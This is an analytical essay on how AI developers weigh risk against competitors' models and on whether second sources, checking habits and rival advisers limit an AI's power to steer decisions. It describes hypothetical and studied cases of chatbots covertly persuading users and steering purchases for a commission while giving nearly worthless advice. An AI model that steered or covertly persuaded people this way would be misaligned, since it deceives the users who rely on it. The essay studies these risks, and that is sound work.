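Comparing a model with the world before AI can overstate how much risk withholding it would prevent. If ten successive models each add one point of risk, the tenth is ten points above the pre-AI baseline. But if the first nine will stay available whatever happens, withholding the tenth prevents only one point. A company that acted on the figure of ten might withhold a useful model for very little gain in safety.

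The post-AI figure is right only if the models in the baseline stay available. The developer of a closed model can later withdraw it or add safeguards, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose the ninth model is closed and the tenth is open, and the tenth raises the risk from nine points to ten when it is released. If the ninth model's developer then fixes its safeguards, the risk would be eight points without the tenth model but still ten with it. The open release now accounts for two points, and it would account for more if other closed models became safer too. An open model's developer should therefore compare it mainly with other open models.

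### Companies that compare themselves with competitors

Some developers have written a post-AI baseline into their safety rules. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues looked at 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

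| Company | Framework date | What the framework provided for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones and so posed a serious risk |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with high or critical capability without comparable ones |
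| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model would count as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It would consider what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It would consider what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

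These provisions date from October 2025 or earlier, and companies revise such documents often. Anthropic, for one, published a new policy in 2026.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic adopted the broader version in October 2024, and the other five companies introduced similar language between February and April 2025.

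Meta's test is the easiest for a model to pass because it has the strictest definition of a dangerous model. It is a leave-one-out test, so if two equally dangerous models were available, neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much justification. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already created a serious risk, lowering its own safeguards would add little to it. OpenAI argued that its safeguards could achieve less if a competitor's model had none. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about falling behind rivals, since safeguards take time and money, although no company states this in its framework.

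Both companies attached conditions. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to make the case for regulation to the US government. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the competitor's release and judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition stops companies from undercutting each other, but they can still lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful developer.

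The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, treats security and safety separately. As Williams and colleagues read it in 2025, a company could compare its security risks with those of open models, but it was less clear whether it could do the same for safety risks. The distinction makes some sense if security means protecting a model from theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. An open model's safety risks are a weaker guide to another model's, partly because many of these risks depend on how many people use the model.

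### When a competitor's unsafe model is a poor excuse

Suppose a model without a certain safeguard gives seriously harmful health advice to one in every 100,000 users. A small company with 10 million users drops the safeguard, and its model harms 100 people. A larger company with 50 million users then does the same, reasoning that a model without the safeguard is already available. Its model harms another 500 people. The first model would not have harmed those 500, because they weren't using it and had no reason to switch. The public-availability argument is about people who are looking for something dangerous, so it doesn't apply to accidents.

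The argument from public availability works better for deliberate misuse, but Williams and colleagues identify three conditions it depends on. Attackers must know that the competitor's model would help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They question the first two conditions because an attacker may, for example, know only the most famous chatbot or lack the equipment to run an open model. They think the third is unlikely to hold because different models have different strengths. If one model is good at planning and another is good at writing code, someone using both may be able to complete a task that neither model could complete alone.

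Companies would also struggle to check whether the comparison is fair. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because its tests couldn't yet determine whether the model needed them. A company that can't be sure about its own model will know even less about a competitor's, especially since competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. Commercial pressure may also lead a company to underestimate how careful its rivals are.

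Mistakes of this kind could spread. Suppose ten companies each assess a competitor's safeguards, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they are weak. There is a 65% chance that at least one company lowers its own safeguards for no good reason. If one did, the others would be right to conclude that a competitor has weak safeguards.

### Fair accounting or an excuse for recklessness?

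Some critics object to judging a company by the risk it adds to what others are already doing. They point out that other industries don't usually allow this. A regulator wouldn't relax an airline's safety rules because another airline has more crashes. A biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless.

The practice has some precedents. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. They also note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more to be fairly low. But regulators closely supervise both fields, so someone is responsible for tracking the total risk. Frontier AI had much less of this supervision when they were writing.

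Defenders of marginal comparison can reply that other ways of judging risk are worse. Without a baseline, an AI company would get the blame for fraud and disinformation that would have happened anyway, and by the same standard so would search engines and public libraries. A refusal that stops no attackers still gets in the way of students and doctors. Total risk is also hard to estimate when the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, whereas researchers can at least run a trial to find out what a model adds.

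These are good reasons to compare a model with web search or with the world before modern AI, but weaker reasons to compare it with a competitor's model. No AI company caused the fraud that predates AI, but the industry as a whole created the risk from competitors' models and could reduce it.

Comparison with competitors lets each developer discount its own risk most when the overall danger is greatest. Suppose three developers each have an independent chance of causing the same irreversible disaster. If the chance is 1% each, the third developer raises the total risk from 1.99% to 2.97%, so its marginal risk is almost as large as its standalone risk. If the chance is 80% each, the third raises the total from 96% to 99.2%, so its marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, a twenty-fifth of its standalone risk. If the developers all rely on the same flawed method, so that their systems either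 all fail or all work, the third developer's marginal risk is zero.

Someone who defends working at a frontier AI company might answer that their case doesn't depend on this calculation, because they believe a careful developer improves the odds of a good outcome, for example by discovering better safety methods or influencing the rules. That claim needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that the developer does little extra harm. It also doesn't support lowering safeguards when a competitor does, since a developer that is valuable because it is more careful than others loses some of that value each time it lowers its safeguards to match theirs.

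The critics' remaining complaint is that the comparison discourages cooperation. Each company takes the others' behaviour as given, though the best outcome might be an agreement that none of them will release a model above some level of risk. Anthropic's 2025 promise to press for regulation partly answers this complaint, because a regulator can act on all the models at once. But under that policy the company could lower its safeguards immediately, while regulation might take years.

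## Do other advisers limit how far one AI can steer a decision?

An AI can have a lot of power over people's decisions even when they can also ask a search engine, a doctor or another company's model. These other sources should make people hard to mislead, because a wrong answer from one source will clash with right answers from the others. But an answer can change many decisions while barely improving them, so an AI can have a lot of power even if its answers have little marginal value.

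### Steering with an almost worthless answer

Suppose a product suits 30 of every 100 customers. Each of those 30 gains 100 by buying it, each of the other 70 loses 100, and customers can't tell which group they are in. Without advice nobody should buy, since the average result would be a loss of 40.

A chatbot can tell which customers a product suits, but its owner earns a commission on every sale. It recommends the product to all 30 customers whom the product suits and to 29 of the other 70. Someone who gets a recommendation has a 51% chance of being suited to the product (30/59), so even a customer who knows exactly how the chatbot works should buy. The chatbot raises sales from 0 to 59, but its advice is worth an average of only 1 per customer (30 gains of 100 minus 29 losses of 100, divided by 100 customers), compared with 30 for honest advice.

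Steering means changing a decision toward what the adviser's answer favours, whether or not this helps the recipient. Here the chatbot steers 59 out of 100 decisions, although its advice is almost worthless.

An adviser's marginal value limits how much harm it can do to a perfect user, who can always ignore it. In the running example, the AI knows the right answer 80 times in 100. If the user has no other source, the AI can deliberately give the wrong answer in 30 of those cases before guessing would work as well. If the user has the 70% search result, the limit is 10, because after that they would do better to follow the search. The search therefore cuts the harm the AI can do by two thirds.

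But this protection works only if people know how often the AI misleads them. Someone who still believes the AI is right 80% of the time will keep following it past either limit. They then have to catch the wrong answers one at a time.

### What a second source has to do

A second source corrects a wrong answer only if the person consults it, it doesn't contain the same error, and the person believes it when it disagrees with the AI. Let c be the share of people who check, s the chance that the second source has the same error, and b the chance that a source without the error changes the person's mind. The share of people who still believe the wrong answer is

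1 − c × (1 − s) × b.

If an AI gives people a wrong answer, and 30% of them check it with an independent source that corrects them 90% of the time, 27% end up with the right answer. If the source instead shares the AI's error 60% of the time and corrects people in 90% of the remaining cases, only 10.8% end up with the right answer.

| Share of people who check | Still misled, independent second source | Still misled, second source shares the error 60% of the time |
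|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 89% |
| 75% | 33% | 73% |
| 100% | 10% | 64% |

If 30% of people check an AI's answers against an independent source, they get a certain amount of protection as a group. If the source shares 60% of the AI's errors, 75% would have to check to get the same protection. Even if everyone checked against that source, most would still be misled by the AI's errors.

The formula assumes that people are equally likely to check every wrong answer. They probably check absurd answers more often than plausible ones, so the formula overstates the danger from obvious blunders and understates the danger from plausible lies.

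### How often people check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source. The question was open-ended, so others may do this without mentioning it. Some of the 75% only look over the grammar or tone.

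About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Some had stopped checking because the AI was usually right. That is reasonable, but it means that rare misleading answers are most likely to go unnoticed when they come from an AI with a good record.

Other surveys had similar results. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated how often they double-check AI responses at 3.41 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale. People may check less often than they report. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) observed people using several chatbots and found that the hover and click rates for references were below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

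The experiment in *The Decision to Verify* made checking unusually easy. It gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a web search button below it. The chatbot was right about half the time, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 people, 82 looked at pages other than AI tools for every question, and 63 never did.

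So the decision to check seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. People who always check are well protected, at least if they find a good source, but an average of 30% or 40% is a poor guide to people who never check. A company that could tell which of its users never check could mislead them with little risk of anyone noticing.

### When the second source makes the same mistake

For many people, the most convenient second source is another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, with 349 models and more options per question,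 the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models tended to share more errors if they came from the same company, but also if they were more accurate, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

This study's 60% leaves out the questions that the second model gets right, so it is not comparable with the 60% in the table above. Suppose the second model correctly answers half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and repeats the first model's wrong answer on 60% of the rest. It then repeats 30% of all the first model's mistakes and gives a different wrong answer on another 20%. If 30% of people ask the second model, and 90% of those who see the right answer accept it, the second model corrects 13.5% of people, half as many as an independent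 source that is always right.

Research from 2026 suggests that shared errors remain common:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%). A vote also gives weak models as much say as strong ones, so shared errors may not be the only reason it did badly.
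- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two responses is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07.
- For *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 is unavoidable, since an event that surprises one good forecaster will usually surprise the others.
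- On yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000. Four models that were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would do so on about 24.

Asking the models how sure they are may not help much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they had in common. The finding is based on only 46 questions, and a few of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

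Given the figure of 0.07, people should probably pick a second model that is very different from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Such a model will raise more false alarms, but it is more likely to disagree when the first model is wrong.

Most of this evidence concerns honest mistakes. If a company made its model favour the company's own products, a rival would have no reason to make its model do the same. A second model may therefore be a much better check on deliberate steering than on honest mistakes. The exceptions are false claims already common on the web, which both models may have learned, and cases where the companies share an interest, such as keeping the same large advertiser.

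### AI answers in the search results

Kelley and colleagues' respondents often described checking an answer as doing a Google search, but a search no longer guarantees a source other than AI. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that found most American adults had seen AI summaries in search results. Of those who had, 46% said they didn't trust the summaries. *The Decision to Verify* notes that most search engines now include AI summaries. Agarwal and Sen found that people who see one are less likely to click through to a website.

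Someone who asks Gemini a question and then checks the answer on Google may therefore read two answers from the same company's models. Starting with ChatGPT at least adds a second company's model, but both models may make the same error. Kelley and colleagues don't report how many people stop at Google's AI summary when they check, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

*The Decision to Verify* had some difficulty keeping AI out of participants' web searches. Its search button first opened a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries, but in a pilot people abandoned it and went to Google. The study then linked the button to Google's "web" tab, which lists results without a summary, though participants could still switch to the ordinary page.

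People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but people who visited more pages without AI summaries were not. The choice of questions probably explains this. The researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search was likely to turn up the same error. The result is a correlation and may not hold for other questions, but it shows that a source without AI isn't necessarily independent.

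### Does a correction change people's minds?

A correct page helps only readers who believe it. The most encouraging evidence that people accept corrections comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In experiments with 3,996 Americans, a language model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. It could substantially raise or lower belief, but later corrections reversed the increase.

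So people who have heard a persuasive falsehood can still change their minds. But in these experiments, the researchers showed people the correction. Outside an experiment, people have to look for one, and they may not feel the need. Participants whose model had argued for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than did those whose model had argued against it, and they trusted AI more afterward.

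In *The Decision to Verify*, people were more likely to agree with wrong answers from a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases than with the same answers in a neutral style. The paper also describes five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. If a second source repeats the error, correlation neglect (treating related sources as independent) can leave people more confident in the wrong answer than if they had never checked.

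### Advisers with different interests

Other advisers can also limit steering before anyone checks anything, if competition changes what each adviser chooses to reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) studies advisers who each decide what evidence to gather about an unknown fact. A receiver sees all the evidence and then acts, and each adviser may want a different action.

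The central step in the argument is that an adviser can add to what the others reveal but can't remove any of it. Suppose a second chatbot, whose owner earns money whenever a customer does not buy, joins the one that earns a commission. The second chatbot gains by identifying the 29 customers who should ignore the recommendation, and the first can't hide that information. Sales fall from 59 to 30, and the advice is now worth 30 per customer. If the second chatbot also earns a commission on sales, it has no reason to reveal anything, and all 59 still buy.

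In this model, adding advisers or making their interests more opposed never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. A particular receiver can still end up worse off, because competing advisers may reveal different information rather than more, and the new information may be less useful for the receiver's decision.

The result needs strong assumptions. Gathering evidence is free, and each adviser can choose any kind, including evidence that overlaps in any way with the others'. The receiver sees all the evidence and interprets it correctly, and nobody can misreport what it shows. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in a more general paper with the same title, show that when advisers have a more limited choice of evidence, competition can increase or reduce what people learn. Neither model covers a chatbot that makes things up.

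In a laboratory experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two competing senders revealed more in total than one did, which supports the basic idea. But a few competitors may not be enough to produce full disclosure. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses senders who each reveal information about their own proposal to win a customer. Each sender reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but discloses everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

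Competition can also push all advisers in the same direction. If users prefer a model that agrees with them, every company has a reason to offer one, and a user who asks a second model will get the same flattery.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They show that a user can sometimes do as well with several biased models as with one perfectly honest model. Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the developers' payoffs is close to the user's own, so the biases roughly cancel out.

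In their example, a doctor choosing between two drugs consults two models, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug. Each model's developer cares about the patient's benefit but also gets a bonus of 20 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, one developer gets the bonus, so the developers' average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 10.

Suppose the models' advice misleads the doctor in a way that harms patients. If either developer switched to honest advice, the doctor would learn which drug is best and prescribe it, and the developers' total payoff would rise. At least one developer would therefore gain by switching, so the misleading advice isn't an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no developer can gain by changing its model alone. This is the core of the proof that patients do as well in every equilibrium as they would with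 an honest model.

The argument weakens if the developers share a bias. Suppose the best treatment is sometimes physiotherapy, which has no sponsor. Whenever the doctor chooses it, the two developers lose a bonus of 20 between them, an average of 10 each. Both models may then keep recommending drugs even when physiotherapy would be better for the patient by up to 10. In general, if the best weighted average of the developers' payoffs (after adding or subtracting a constant) is always within ε of the user's payoff, the user can lose up to 2ε. Here ε is 5, which gives the maximum loss of 10.

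Collina and colleagues also assume that all the models have the same information, that developers fix their models' behaviour in advance, and that the user knows how each model behaves. The last assumption is probably the hardest to meet. If the doctor can't tell that one model has become honest, the doctor won't follow its advice more often, so its developer has less to gain from the change. In another version of the result, the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one. That is realistic for a hospital choosing a supplier, but most individuals can't run such a test.

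To test whether biases might cancel, Collina and colleagues gave a small language model 100 variations of the same instruction and compared its ratings with a target. The best weighted average of the 100 had about half the squared error of the best single variation on ethical questions, and less than a third on film ratings. An unweighted average did poorly, and on film ratings it was worse than the best single variation. They also found that a weighted mix of different models' answers to opinion polls was closer to people's answers than any one model's. These results show that suitable weights often exist, but not that the companies' commercial interests cancel out, and the research on shared errors gives reason to expect that some of the models' flaws won't cancel.

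### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the most direct test of covert steering in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

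Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy (0.034 standard deviations), and the one open conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21 points (0.36 standard deviations).

All three groups had similar access to news, friends and other websites, so these sources can explain the difference only if they undid more of the covert persuasion than of the open kind. This is possible, because people had up to eight weeks to hear the other side after a covert argument. If they answered the final survey soon after the open conversation, they had almost no time to hear a reply to it. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments show that persuasion can be reversed. But if covert argument would otherwise have been as effective as the open conversation, other sources would have had to cancel about 90% of its effect.

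A simpler explanation is that the topic rarely came up. If one person in ten had a covert conversation as persuasive as the open one, and the rest had none, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the researchers found.

The covert arguments were probably also weaker. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers mainly because it could quickly produce more information. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that slips an argument into a conversation about something else can't use that advantage fully.

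Secrecy probably doesn't explain the small effect, since people seem to resist persuasion more when they know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuaded people less after disclosing their intent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation also helps people resist.

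Other sources may have contributed, but the experiment didn't show this directly, and rare exposure could explain the gap without them. Velez and colleagues emphasize that chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the strong effects in studies have not appeared in the real world.

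This limit exists because people control what they talk about, and it doesn't apply when they ask for advice. Someone who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy has raised the topic, often has no firm opinion, and will probably act on the answer soon. Companies also have a growing financial incentive to use such conversations for marketing, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out. The small effect on political views is therefore weak evidence about how far a chatbot can steer purchases, medical choices and other decisions that people bring to it.

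Even in politics, a 1-point shift could matter if the same chatbot reached most voters. Among 100 million people, it would change a million opinions, enough to decide a close vote. Rival chatbots that argued for the other side might cancel the effect, but chatbots that all argued for the same side would not.
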